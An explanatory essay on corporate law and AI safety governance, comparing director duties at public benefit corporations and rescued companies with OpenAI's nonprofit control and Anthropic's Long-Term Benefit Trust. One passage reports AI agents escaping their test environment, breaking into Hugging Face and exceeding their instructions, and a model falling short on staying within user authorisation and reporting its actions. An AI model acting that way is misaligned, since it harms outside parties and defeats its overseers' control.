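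Cook dismissed the suit. He held that a duty to get the best price cannot coexist with a statutory duty to balance three interests, so *Revlon*'s price rule does not apply to public benefit corporations. He left open whether judges should apply some other form of closer review to a sale of control. According to *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, by Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, he read the "ordinary, sound judgment" test as forbidding only waste of the company's assets. The shareholders had also complained only about their own financial interests, not the balance as a whole. In the earlier example of the two bidders, a public benefit corporation's board could accept the $40 billion offer.

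The board could also accept the $44 billion and close the safety team. Section 365 does not rank the three interests, and it protects a director who gives safety little weight as much as one who gives it a lot. Under section 365, directors also have no duty to the people the company affects or to those its public benefit is meant to help, so someone harmed by an AI model could not use the section to sue them.

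Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and section 367 requires them to own at least 2 percent of the shares between them. At a listed company, $2 million of stock is enough if that is less than 2 percent. Plaintiffs would therefore need $6 billion of stock at an unlisted developer worth $300 billion, but after a listing one shareholder with $2 million of stock could sue. Section 366 requires the company to report at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit, but it has to send the report only to shareholders unless its charter or bylaws require publication.

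Investors with enough shares to sue are more likely to complain that a board has done too much for the public than too little. A government that had rescued the company might be an exception. It could hold enough shares to sue for the public's sake, and sovereign immunity, which protects it from suits, would not stop it from bringing one. But it would have to show that the directors were uninformed, conflicted or irrational, and a government with a majority of the votes would find it easier to replace them than to sue.

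The government's directors might have trouble proving that they were disinterested. MPower's board kept the lender's two directors out of the negotiations with the lender, and a rescued company should likewise keep the government's directors out of its negotiations with the government. Delaying a release to protect the public is different, because the government would gain nothing that other people did not. It is uncertain whether a judge would agree, particularly if the director were a serving official.

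### Promises made in advance

A company can also settle some of these questions in advance. In *McRitchie*, Laster pointed out that shareholders who wanted directors to serve wider interests could write that into the charter, and he identified three ways to do so under Delaware's corporation statute. Section 102(a)(3) lets a charter limit the company's purpose, section 102(b)(1) lets it restrict what the company or its directors may do, and section 141(a) lets it tailor the directors' duties. OpenAI's charter does something like this for safety decisions. A charter can also create a class of stock with special voting rights, under section 151(a) in the Delaware Code's *Stock and Dividends*. A government could hold one such share, with a veto over the release of certain models and no claim on profits.

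Amending a charter takes a shareholder vote, which may be too slow in a rescue. A contract between the company and the government is quicker, and Delaware has recently strengthened such contracts. The founder of Moelis & Company, an investment bank, had an agreement giving him a say over many of the board's decisions. In February 2024 the Court of Chancery held that parts of the agreement unlawfully took power away from the board. Delaware's legislature responded by adding section 122(18) to the corporation statute, effective August 1, 2024.

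Section 122(18) lets a company promise a current or future shareholder that it will not take certain actions, or will take them only with someone else's consent. The company can also promise that its board will act in a certain way. The board decides what the company must receive in return, and rescue money would qualify. The contract cannot contradict the charter or contain anything that Delaware law would forbid in a charter. If the company breaks its promise, the shareholder has whatever remedies the law governing the contract provides.

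The section is still in force. On January 20, 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the ruling against Moelis, but only because the shareholder, a firefighters' pension fund, had waited nine years to sue, which was too long (Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss, 2026, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement*). The court did not decide whether the agreement had broken the old law. That question now matters little, because the section also covers earlier agreements that were not already being challenged in court (Baker Donelson, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis Decision*). While the section was still a bill, Kahan and Rock, whose work on government shareholders appears earlier, warned that it would hollow out the board's authority.

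A government that wants safety could require an AI developer, in return for public money, to promise not to release a model until an outside tester confirms that it meets a stated standard. Directors who then voted to wait would be keeping the company's promise, much as TEPCO's directors obey the law when they pay compensation for Fukushima. They would not have to decide whether the public's interests outweighed the shareholders'.

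A promise to one shareholder binds the company only as long as that shareholder wants it to, so a later administration that wanted the model released quickly could simply consent. A charter provision would be harder to set aside because removing it would normally take a shareholder vote, although a government with a majority of the shares would win that vote. A government that expected its successors to care less about safety could give the consent right to an independent tester or trust, since section 122(18) allows companies to require the approval of people other than the shareholder.

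### An invented vote

An invented example shows how these rules would work. An AI company with nine directors, two of them appointed by the government, is about to release a new model. Delaying the release would cost the company $2 billion in lost sales and extra testing, but would remove a 1 percent chance of an accident that does $500 billion of harm. The company would bear $50 billion of that harm through compensation and lost business.

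The delay costs $2 billion and prevents an expected loss of $5 billion (1 percent of $500 billion), so society as a whole gains $3 billion. The shareholders pay the full $2 billion but avoid an expected loss of only $0.5 billion (1 percent of $50 billion). They lose a net $1.5 billion, so the delay is a safety priority.

The result changes with the share of the harm that falls on the company.

| Harm the company would bear | Expected loss it avoids by waiting | Net effect on shareholders | Net effect on society |
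|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $0.5 billion | Lose $1.5 billion | Gains $3 billion |
| $200 billion | $2 billion | Break even | Gains $3 billion |
| $300 billion | $3 billion | Gain $1 billion | Gains $3 billion |

Above $200 billion the conflict disappears, because a director who cared only about shareholders would also want to wait. In general, if waiting costs *C*, the chance of an accident is *p*, the total harm is *H* and the company's part of it is *L*, the two interests conflict only when

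*pL* < *C* < *pH*

Stricter liability laws would raise *L* and narrow the conflict, but only up to a point. Shareholders cannot lose more than their shares are worth, so a company worth $100 billion cannot bear $200 billion of harm. A newly rescued company would probably be worth much less than before, so it would have less to lose from an accident.

The directors' estimate of the risk matters as much as the company's share of the harm. With the other figures unchanged, waiting helps society if the chance of an accident is above 0.4 percent, but helps shareholders only if it is above 4 percent. Nobody can measure that chance precisely. A director who honestly puts it at 5 percent can vote to wait for the shareholders' sake, and the business judgment rule would protect that vote. At an ordinary company, a director who accepts the 1 percent figure needs another business reason to wait, one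 not counted in the $50 billion, such as the danger that regulators would shut the company down.

The two government-appointed directors need three more votes to delay the release. At an ordinary company, colleagues who accept the figures have good reason to vote for the release. At a public benefit corporation, all nine directors could properly vote either way. The two directors could insist that the board hear the testers in person, and they could record their objections. That might persuade some colleagues, particularly if an accident could ruin the company.

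The government could also pay the company $1.5 billion to wait. The shareholders would lose nothing, and the rest of society would still be $3 billion better off. Voting for the deal would not breach a director's duty to the company, although the two government-appointed directors would probably have to leave the decision to the others. But companies would learn that they could earn money by proposing dangerous releases. A condition in the rescue agreement avoids that problem, because the government pays once, before anyone knows which models will be dangerous.

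### Should directors owe duties to the public?

Some reformers would remove the conflict by making directors responsible to the public as well as to shareholders. Their best argument, which is also the one behind McRitchie's suit, is that when most of the harm falls on outsiders, a board that faithfully serves its shareholders will take risks that make society worse off, as in the invented example. Directors often know about the danger before any regulator does and can act without waiting for a new law.

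Strine's own views moved in this direction. As a judge, he told reformers to pass strong regulations, and said that if corporate law was to protect groups other than shareholders, it should give them rights they could enforce. After leaving the bench, he grew more sympathetic to changing corporate law itself, partly because he thought powerful companies were weakening the political process that was supposed to regulate them.

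The main objection is that nobody could hold such directors to account. A director who must serve shareholders, customers and the public can defend almost any decision as good for one of them. In the invented example, a judge applying a general duty to balance interests could not say that either vote was wrong. Section 365 leaves this problem unsolved, since it lets directors consider the public but gives the public no right to sue them. Kahan and Rock (2023), whom Laster quotes, add that if voters cannot agree on how to deal with social problems, shareholders are unlikely to do better. Laster also doubted that Delaware could impose a wider duty, because companies that disliked it would incorporate in another state.

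Laster's point is weaker for a rescued company, because Congress could set its directors' duties and the company could not escape them by moving to another state. Congress did something similar when it let FHFA act in its own interests as conservator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. A wider duty could still make directors less accountable, though the loss is easy to exaggerate. Under the present rules, GM's directors did not have to answer in court for a reporting system that failed to alert them to a deadly defect. Shareholders' most reliable way to control directors is to replace them, and they could still do so under a wider duty.

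A narrow duty is easier to enforce than a general one, because whether a board gave the public enough weight is a matter of opinion. If the duty were instead to wait for an outside tester's approval before releasing a model, a judge could decide from the dates whether the board had complied.

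## How does the OpenAI nonprofit's control of the company's board compare?

On questions of safety and security, OpenAI's directors may consider only the company's mission, not what a decision will cost its shareholders. No government-appointed director at GM, AIG or the rescued banks worked under such a rule. OpenAI accepted it in October 2025 so that two state attorneys general would not oppose its restructuring. The nonprofit, which chooses the company's directors, is supposed to enforce it. The nonprofit had tested its control once before, in November 2023, when its directors dismissed the chief executive, but he returned within five days.

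### A board that owed investors nothing

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. Donations could not pay for the computing power it needed, so in 2019 the nonprofit created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money. It capped investors' returns, with a limit of 100 times their investment for the first investors, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. In the subsidiary's operating agreement, OpenAI advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation".

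The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary. Because the nonprofit had no shareholders, its directors chose their own successors and owed their fiduciary duty to the nonprofit and its mission. If they thought a profitable product was too dangerous to sell, they could block its sale without having to argue that investors would eventually benefit. Microsoft invested $13 billion in OpenAI between 2019 and 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, but Microsoft had no vote on the board.

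### Five days in November 2023

On November 17, 2023, four of the nonprofit's six directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. The four were OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, held the other two seats. The directors announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them and gave no examples.

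Nobody seriously disputed the directors' legal power to fire Altman, but they had not prepared for the reaction. Investors pressed for his return, and the board appointed two interim chief executives in three days. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to accept unless the directors resigned. Many employees were about to sell some of their stakes in the company in a deal that valued it at $86 billion, though money was not necessarily their only motive. Rosie Campbell, then an employee, later testified that she had understood Altman's return to be the best way to stop OpenAI from falling apart.

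Late on November 21 the directors agreed to take Altman back as chief executive. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chairman.

Toner and McCauley concluded in a 2024 article that AI companies' self-governance could not reliably withstand the pressure to make a profit. They gave evidence in 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI came to trial. According to Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud*, Toner described OpenAI's mission as "deeply related" to safety, and McCauley accused Altman of dishonesty about the launch of the GPT-4 Turbo model. Musk's expert on nonprofits, the law professor David Schizer, testified that a board may properly fire a chief executive who is not advancing the mission, according to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site.

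The new board's account suggests a different lesson, that the structure was sound but four directors had used it badly. In March 2024 the board published the conclusions of a law firm's review, which attributed Altman's dismissal to a breakdown of trust and not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The review also found that the old board had acted in haste, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond.

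Both accounts can be right. The directors might have kept more of the staff on their side if they had explained themselves. But the company's value lay largely in people who could leave together for Microsoft, which would have limited even a well-prepared board. The episode is a poor test of whether directors can put safety first, since the board gave Altman's dishonesty as its reason for firing him. But it shows that the nonprofit could not hold out against the employees and investors the business depended on.

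A government that has just rescued a company is in a stronger position than the OpenAI nonprofit. The Treasury could insist on a new chief executive at GM because GM had no other source of money. But a rescued AI developer's researchers could still leave for a competitor, and the government's directors would need to retain enough of them to keep the company running.

### The terms of October 2025

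Altman testified that moving to a for-profit structure was the only way to raise the money OpenAI needed, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). A forum post, *The OpenAI governance transition*, reports that SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, made part of a $40 billion investment in 2025 conditional on a change of this kind.

OpenAI first proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, and California, where it operates, supervise charities and could have gone to court to block the change. Nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI told him that the petition contained "serious misconceptions" (OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025)). By then, after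 prompting from both attorneys general, it had agreed to leave the nonprofit in control.

The business became a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26 percent, worth some $130 billion, according to San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General*. Microsoft held roughly 27 percent. The restructuring also removed the cap on investors' returns. In March 2026 the company raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. If all of that money bought new shares, the foundation's stake fell to about 22.3 percent. That estimate comes from Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by advocacy groups that consider the restructuring a loss for the public and have tracked OpenAI's compliance since.

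The foundation's power over the company's board comes from special shares called Class N common stock, so it does not shrink if the foundation's ownership percentage falls. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with the nonprofit, the foundation's board has the sole power to appoint the company's directors for as long as the foundation holds these shares. The foundation can also remove directors, although the memorandum does not describe that power as exclusive. The company needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell the business or, with an exception for acquisitions, create other shares that vote on directors.

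The Delaware attorney general, Kathy Jennings, secured similar terms. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the company's directors must consider only the mission on safety and security issues and "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". The company wrote this rule into its charter, where it replaces the loose balancing that section 365 would otherwise require on these questions.

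The rule does not make safety the only consideration. The mission is for AGI to benefit everyone, and a director may honestly believe that an early release serves it, because the model will help doctors or because a less careful competitor would otherwise take the lead. A director may also consider money, reasoning that OpenAI must earn enough to stay among the leading developers. But directors are not allowed to accept a danger simply because avoiding it would cost shareholders too much. OpenAI's charter therefore gives directors an incentive to describe business reasons as public ones, whereas ordinary company law gives them an incentive to do the opposite.

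Much also depends on which questions count as safety and security, and OpenAI has not published its interpretation. Withholding a model that could help someone build a weapon clearly counts. *Not For Private Gain* asks whether the company's Pentagon contract counted too.

### The committee that can stop a release

The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to a model or halt its release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Under the memorandum, a contract between the foundation and the company must also give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security decisions. OpenAI gives the contract to the attorney general but has not published it.

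Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. He must not be a director of the company, so he has no vote on its board, but he may attend all its board and committee meetings and receives everything its directors regularly receive. A government-appointed director usually has a vote but doubtful authority to report back to the government.

In September 2026, Kolter was the only one of the foundation's ten directors who did not also sit on the company's board. Every other member of his committee must therefore be a director of the company whose releases the committee can stop. This overlap creates no legal conflict on safety questions, where both jobs carry the same duty, but it does on other questions. For example, the company must give the foundation the staff and technology it reasonably needs without charge, and if the two disagree, the foundation's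 board decides. The same nine people would be on both sides, like the Signal directors in *Weinberger*.

The attorneys general asked for a second director to serve only on the foundation's board by late October 2026, within a year of the restructuring. In July OpenAI added David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the bank BNY, to both boards. Both banks are OpenAI customers. According to Not For Private Gain, six of the foundation's ten directors, including Altman and Taylor, have commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. The memorandum requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent, but lets the company's board decide who qualifies. It also requires people on both boards to take annual training in fiduciary duties, which the company's compliance chief and outside lawyers provide.

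The committee consists of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone at the foundation works full time on overseeing the company. The foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026 and still had no chief executive that September. When a lawyer at the Musk trial asked Taylor, who chairs both boards, whether the nonprofit had staff for safety research, he replied that the company "does AI research and ensures safety" and that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization". The question was about research, so his answer is not an admission that the foundation neglects oversight, but it is an odd description of the body that is supposed to check whether the company ensures safety.

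### Who can enforce the terms

The foundation could enforce the mission-only rule by replacing directors who ignored it, but nine of its ten directors also sit on the company's board and would be judging themselves. Other shareholders could in theory sue over a breach of the charter. They have little reason to, because a director who broke the rule would usually have done so for their benefit.

Under Delaware law, Attorney General Jennings represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity". Not For Private Gain quotes her as saying that her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom". Attorney General Bonta of California can take a dispute over the memorandum to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The foundation must give him 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission or weaker Class N rights, and he can hire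 experts to examine the plan at the foundation's expense. The foundation's strategy committee must be available to meet his office twice a year, and senior people from the company must be available every quarter.

These rights let Bonta find out about a plan, but he has no veto and the memorandum sets no penalties. To stop a plan, he would have to persuade a judge that the foundation had broken its promises or its duties as a charity. California also has something to lose from a dispute with OpenAI. According to the memorandum, the company provides thousands of jobs and contributes more than a billion dollars a year to the state's economy, and the first term keeps both headquarters in California. The state owns no shares in OpenAI, unlike the Treasury in GM's case, but it benefits from the company's growth. The memorandum can end only if both sides agree in writing, but a future attorney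 general could agree to release OpenAI from it.

Musk tried to enforce the original mission himself by suing Altman, Brockman and OpenAI in 2024. He had helped found OpenAI and given it $38 million, and he accused them of stealing a charity. He asked the court to make OpenAI pay more than $130 billion to the nonprofit, remove Altman and Brockman, and undo the restructuring (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*).

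On May 18, 2026, an advisory jury of nine took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, so it never had to decide whether Altman and Brockman had betrayed the mission. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, adopted the finding. Musk said he would appeal and asked for a separate judgment so that he could do so at once, but by mid-August the judge had not entered one and he had not filed a notice of appeal. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese legal commentary, explains that his competition claims were still pending and that the judge had appointed a mediator for the whole case. No court has ruled on what the nonprofit's directors must do for the mission, so Bonta and Jennings would be arguing the point for the first time.

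### What the structure did in 2026

When the attorneys general announced their terms, Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025)). Kolter's testimony at the Musk trial weakens that claim. He said that the committee had twice formally asked to delay a model, and had caused other delays by requesting more data before its final review. He also said that he had met no pushback. He did not publicly identify the models, so outsiders cannot tell how much the delays cost or whether managers would have waited anyway.

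The power to stop a release did not help in July, when the harm occurred during testing. Agents built on OpenAI's models escaped the isolated environment where the company was testing their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. On June 27, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 4 the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the evaluations three days later, shortly before the attack.

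The committee oversees the development and release of models, so it could have looked into the evaluations if it had known what was happening. OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone told the committee about the earlier escapes, but has said the committee will oversee its investigation of the incident. At GM, the risk committee had been poorly informed about the ignition switch.

OpenAI then slowed down. In August it kept many training and testing jobs for its next model, Astra, on hold until they met stricter security requirements. It also promised to update its Preparedness Framework, the published policy for deciding when a model is safe enough. The existing version, from April 2025, set no safeguards for a model whose hacking skills reached the highest risk level. According to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), the company paused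 training of its most advanced models in late September after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions, and said it would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards. A few days later it shelved the release of a newer version, GPT-6.1 Astra.

The public evidence suggests that managers made both decisions. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, explained the second one for the company, and NPR reported that the concerns came from OpenAI's researchers. Jain said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorised and for telling them what it had done (CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). Neither outlet mentioned a vote by either board or an order from the committee. The committee may still have influenced the decisions, because managers who expected it to reject a model at its final review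 would have had a reason to withdraw the model first. In that case, outsiders would see only the managers' announcement.

It is also hard to say whether safety was the reason for shelving the model. Directors who thought only of shareholders might have agreed to wait, because an agent that goes beyond its instructions is a poor product as well as a danger to other people, and another break-in would have hurt a company preparing to go public. The announcement also came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump.

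### A share offering

OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock-market listing in June 2026 but had not decided when to go ahead (Wehner 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). Altman has since suggested that a listing before 2027 is unlikely, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI IPO Date*. OpenAI has announced no change to the foundation's control as part of the listing.

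Selling ordinary shares would not by itself remove the foundation's control, because the foundation would still choose the directors through its Class N stock. However, the foundation may give up that stock if its own board decides to. If investors or banks asked for a more conventional structure, nine people who also sit on the company's board would decide whether to agree, and Bonta would have three weeks to respond. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm in its first annual report on the mission that the foundation's powers and the committee's contract will remain in force after a listing.

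### How the foundation differs from a government on the board

| | Government-appointed director at a rescued company | OpenAI's nonprofit |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | The government chooses, usually until it sells its stake or the company repays it | The foundation's directors choose the company's directors, whatever the size of its stake, and also choose their own successors |
| Legal duty | To the company and all its shareholders, except in a conservatorship | To the mission alone on safety and security; on other matters the company's directors balance several interests |
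| Outside enforcement | Minority shareholders can sue the director, while sovereign immunity largely protects the government | The attorneys general of Delaware and California can sue for the public |
| Dependence on investors | Low during the rescue, higher once the government wants to sell its shares | High throughout |

OpenAI's directors have the clearer legal duty, because they may support a safety measure even if they expect it to hurt shareholders. In the hypothetical vote on delaying a dangerous model, they would have to ignore the $1.5 billion net loss to shareholders and consider only whether the delay served humanity, which on those figures it would. If they voted to release the model anyway, the foundation's committee could stop the release, whereas the government's two directors could only try to persuade their colleagues.

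Enforcement is also better, at least on paper, because the attorneys general can act for the people a product might injure. They appoint no directors and own no shares, so they can sue the company without suing their own appointees or lowering the value of the state's investment. The federal government would become less independent of OpenAI if the company went ahead with its proposal to give the government a 5 percent stake.

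One weakness of the nonprofit is that its directors answer to nobody for their appointments to the company's board unless an attorney general can show a breach of duty, whereas a government answers to voters, however loosely, for the directors it appoints. The foundation directors' independence from politics is useful if a president wants a model released early, but it did not protect them from pressure from the company's own staff in 2023.

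Much of the staff's and investors' power that week came from money, and OpenAI needs far more money now. SmartAsset cites reports that the company expects to spend nearly $280 billion more than it takes in between 2026 and 2030. The foundation cannot supply that, since most of its wealth is in OpenAI shares. A government that rescues an AI developer provides the money itself, so its directors could delay a release without worrying that investors would refuse to fund the next one.

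## How does Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust compare?

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust resembles the AIG trust more than the OpenAI Foundation. As at AIG, a few outsiders hold special stock on behalf of others and use it to choose directors, in Anthropic's case most of the board. Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake in the company and do not run it, whereas nearly all of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the OpenAI company's board.

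### What the trust was supposed to fix

Anthropic explained in 2023 why it created the trust. Customers and suppliers can bargain with a company over the harm its products do to them, but the general public cannot, and Anthropic thought AI might do the public unusually great harm. Only shareholders can elect, remove and sue directors. Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation let its directors weigh the public's interests, but it did not make them accountable to anyone who wanted them to do so. Anthropic meant the trust to be "a different kind of stockholder" that would want directors to weigh those interests.

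Anthropic expected the trustees to deal with extreme events and stay out of ordinary business, where it thought safety and profit usually went together. It said the trust could, for example, make sure the company's leaders had reason to check new models for catastrophic risks, rather than caring only about being first to market. Anthropic called the trust an experiment that it was not yet ready to recommend to others.

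Two months later OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, and Anthropic's investors and clients asked Brian Israel, the company's general counsel, whether the same could happen there. He told them it could not, according to Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. Anthropic's directors had to consider investors' interests, while OpenAI's owed investors nothing. That difference would have reassured investors, but it also means a director who wants to put safety first has more interests to weigh.

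### What the trustees must do

The lawyers who designed the trust wrote about it the same year in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. John Morley is a law professor at Yale, and David Berger and Amy Simmerman are partners at Wilson Sonsini, a firm that still advises Anthropic. They describe the trust as a purpose trust under Delaware law. The beneficiaries of an ordinary trust can sue trustees who neglect them, but a purpose trust has a purpose instead of beneficiaries, so its founders must decide who can enforce it.

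Anthropic gave the right to sue the trustees to the company and to groups of shareholders who have held enough of its equity for long enough. Members of the public have no such right, although the trust exists largely for their sake. The company is unlikely to sue while the trustees have chosen most of its directors. Large shareholders are more likely to complain that the trustees have been too cautious than too lax.

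The trust has the same purpose as the company. The trustees must use their powers to ensure that Anthropic responsibly balances the three interests that any public benefit corporation must consider. The public benefit named in Anthropic's charter is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity gains from it over the long term. The trustees may therefore choose directors who would accept a large loss to prevent an accident, but this duty doesn't require them to. OpenAI's rule is stricter on safety and security questions because it forbids directors to consider shareholders' returns.

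Anthropic chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then, the trustees have elected their own successors after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. Trustees serve one-year terms, so the others decide each year whether to keep them.

Anthropic must also give the trust advance notice of certain actions that could significantly change the company or its business, and the trustees may ask for any information or resources they reasonably need. The company can refuse in order to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid a cost that clearly outweighs the benefit. Neither Anthropic nor its lawyers listed the actions that require notice, so it is unclear whether the release of a dangerous model would be one of them. Notice is much weaker than the OpenAI Foundation's right to refuse approval. A trustee who objected to a plan could try to persuade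 the board or replace some of its members, but could not veto the plan.

### How the trust reached a majority

The trust was to elect one of Anthropic's five directors in 2023, then two, then three. The dates depended partly on how much money the company raised, but the trust was to elect a majority within four years. Investors who put money in during 2023 or later also received the right to elect one director.

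On April 14, 2026, Anthropic announced that the trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drugmaker Novartis, to its board, and that directors appointed by the trust now made up a majority. Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, tried to work out in an online discussion who the others were. A majority of the seven-member board meant at least four directors. Anthropic had earlier credited the trust with appointing Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, and Jay Kreps, a software executive, which made three with Narasimhan.

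Kingston first assumed that the fourth was Chris Liddell, a former White House official who had joined the board in February, although Anthropic had not mentioned the trust when it announced his appointment. He later thought the company was more likely counting Daniela Amodei, its president and the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. If so, the trust's majority included one of the managers the board was supposed to oversee.

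Kreps left the board on May 22, less than six weeks after the announcement. By Kingston's count, that left three directors appointed by the trust and three elected by shareholders. The trust's power to fill a majority of seats did not guarantee it a majority of votes while one seat was empty.

### The trustees

When Kingston was writing, only one of the five original trustees remained: Neil Buddy Shah, a global health executive who chairs the trust. Kingston listed two others, the national-security specialist Richard Fontaine and the economist Ben Bernanke. Anthropic (2026) had announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, was joining the trust, but Kingston did not list him. The November 2026 prospectus still describes a trust intended to have five members, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

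Bernanke chaired the Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014 and led the board that approved AIG's rescue, although the New York Fed drew up the agreement for the AIG trust. Anthropic said his work would include contributing to its research on how AI is changing the economy. Shah praised the "expertise, independence, and sound judgment" he had shown in the financial crisis.

Critics are more concerned about who has left. The original trustees included Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to keep AI systems under human control. Zach Stein-Perlman, whom Kingston quotes, worried that the trust's two AI safety experts might have left without being replaced by anyone from their field, while the directors the trust chose were not AI safety experts either. Kingston thought the remaining trustees could represent concerns about foreign policy and the economy well,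 but concerns about losing control of AI less well. He noted that Bernanke had endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that building superhuman AI would kill everyone.

The trustees can leave model testing to others and ask the company for resources to pay for advice, but they have to judge whether the directors they chose are asking the right questions. GM's directors had plenty of business experience and still accepted reports that never mentioned the ignition switch. A trustee who knows how developers test for dangerous behaviour would be more likely to notice that kind of gap.

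### The founders' votes

Anthropic set out its plans for a stock-market listing in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document in which a company describes itself to investors before selling them shares. The version it filed on October 26 was the seventh draft. A lawyer who compared the drafts for The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) found that the first had no special share for the founders. A later draft added a single share carrying 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, for Founder LLC, a company the seven founders own.

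The listing divides Anthropic's stock into five classes.

| Class | Holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most of the directors; generally no other votes | None |
| F | Founder LLC | 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | None |
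| A | Investors, including the public, and the founders | One vote a share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Google and Amazon | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |

Each founder still involved has one vote on how to use the Class F share. If they cannot agree, its votes are cast in proportion to everyone else's. The founders together also own about 1.7 billion Class A shares, including some options, so they have a lot of money at stake even though the Class F share pays nothing. They have promised to give away 80 percent of their wealth, which reduces that stake but does not remove it.

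The Los Angeles Times complained in *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) that public shareholders would have "zero voice" and would have to trust the founders. That is slightly exaggerated, because public shareholders can vote and would decide the result if the founders were deadlocked. But they cannot outvote the founders when the founders agree, and they have no say over the directors the trust elects.

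The trust's majority on Anthropic's board depends on a seat it does not fully control. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a summary of press coverage, describes a board of seven. The trust elects three directors by itself, and shareholders elect another three, with the founders holding a majority of the shareholder votes. The trust nominates the seventh director, but cannot appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, likewise calls one of the trust's seats "trickier" than the others.

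Nasdaq, where Anthropic plans to list its shares, normally expects independent directors to handle nominations. Anthropic is exempt because the trust's power over the board makes it a "controlled company" under the exchange's rules. Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the nominating committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The exemption therefore lets a founder help decide who fills one of the trust's seats.

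Anthropic's trustees cannot dismiss Dario Amodei directly, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, so they would need four of the seven directors to vote for a new chief executive. They could count on the three they can replace at will. The seventh director would probably be sympathetic, since the trust nominated that person, but could side with the founders without fear of removal. AIG's trustees, by contrast, had enough votes to replace every director.

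Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee, made up of Narasimhan and Liddell. GM's board had no committee responsible for all safety matters while its cars had the faulty switch, so this improves on what the Treasury accepted there. Both members come from outside management, and Narasimhan runs a business that must test its products before it can sell them. The committee belongs to the company's own board, whereas OpenAI's equivalent belongs to the foundation.

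### Who can overrule the trust?

Anthropic wanted to be able to reverse the trust's powers because the trust was untested. The 2023 rules let the trustees and shareholders change the trust together. Until the trust could elect a majority of the board, the trustees could also change it together with the directors. As a last resort, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Morley and colleagues called this a failsafe for investors and said that the required majority would grow over time, but gave no figure.

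The figure later became public. Longterm Wiki (2026), citing the company's charter as it stood before the offering, reports that from November 2025, changing the trust without the trustees' consent required either 85 percent of the voting power or 75 percent of a block of stock tied to the founders. Shareholders with a little over 15 percent of the votes could block a change under the first rule, but the second gave the founders a separate way to make one.

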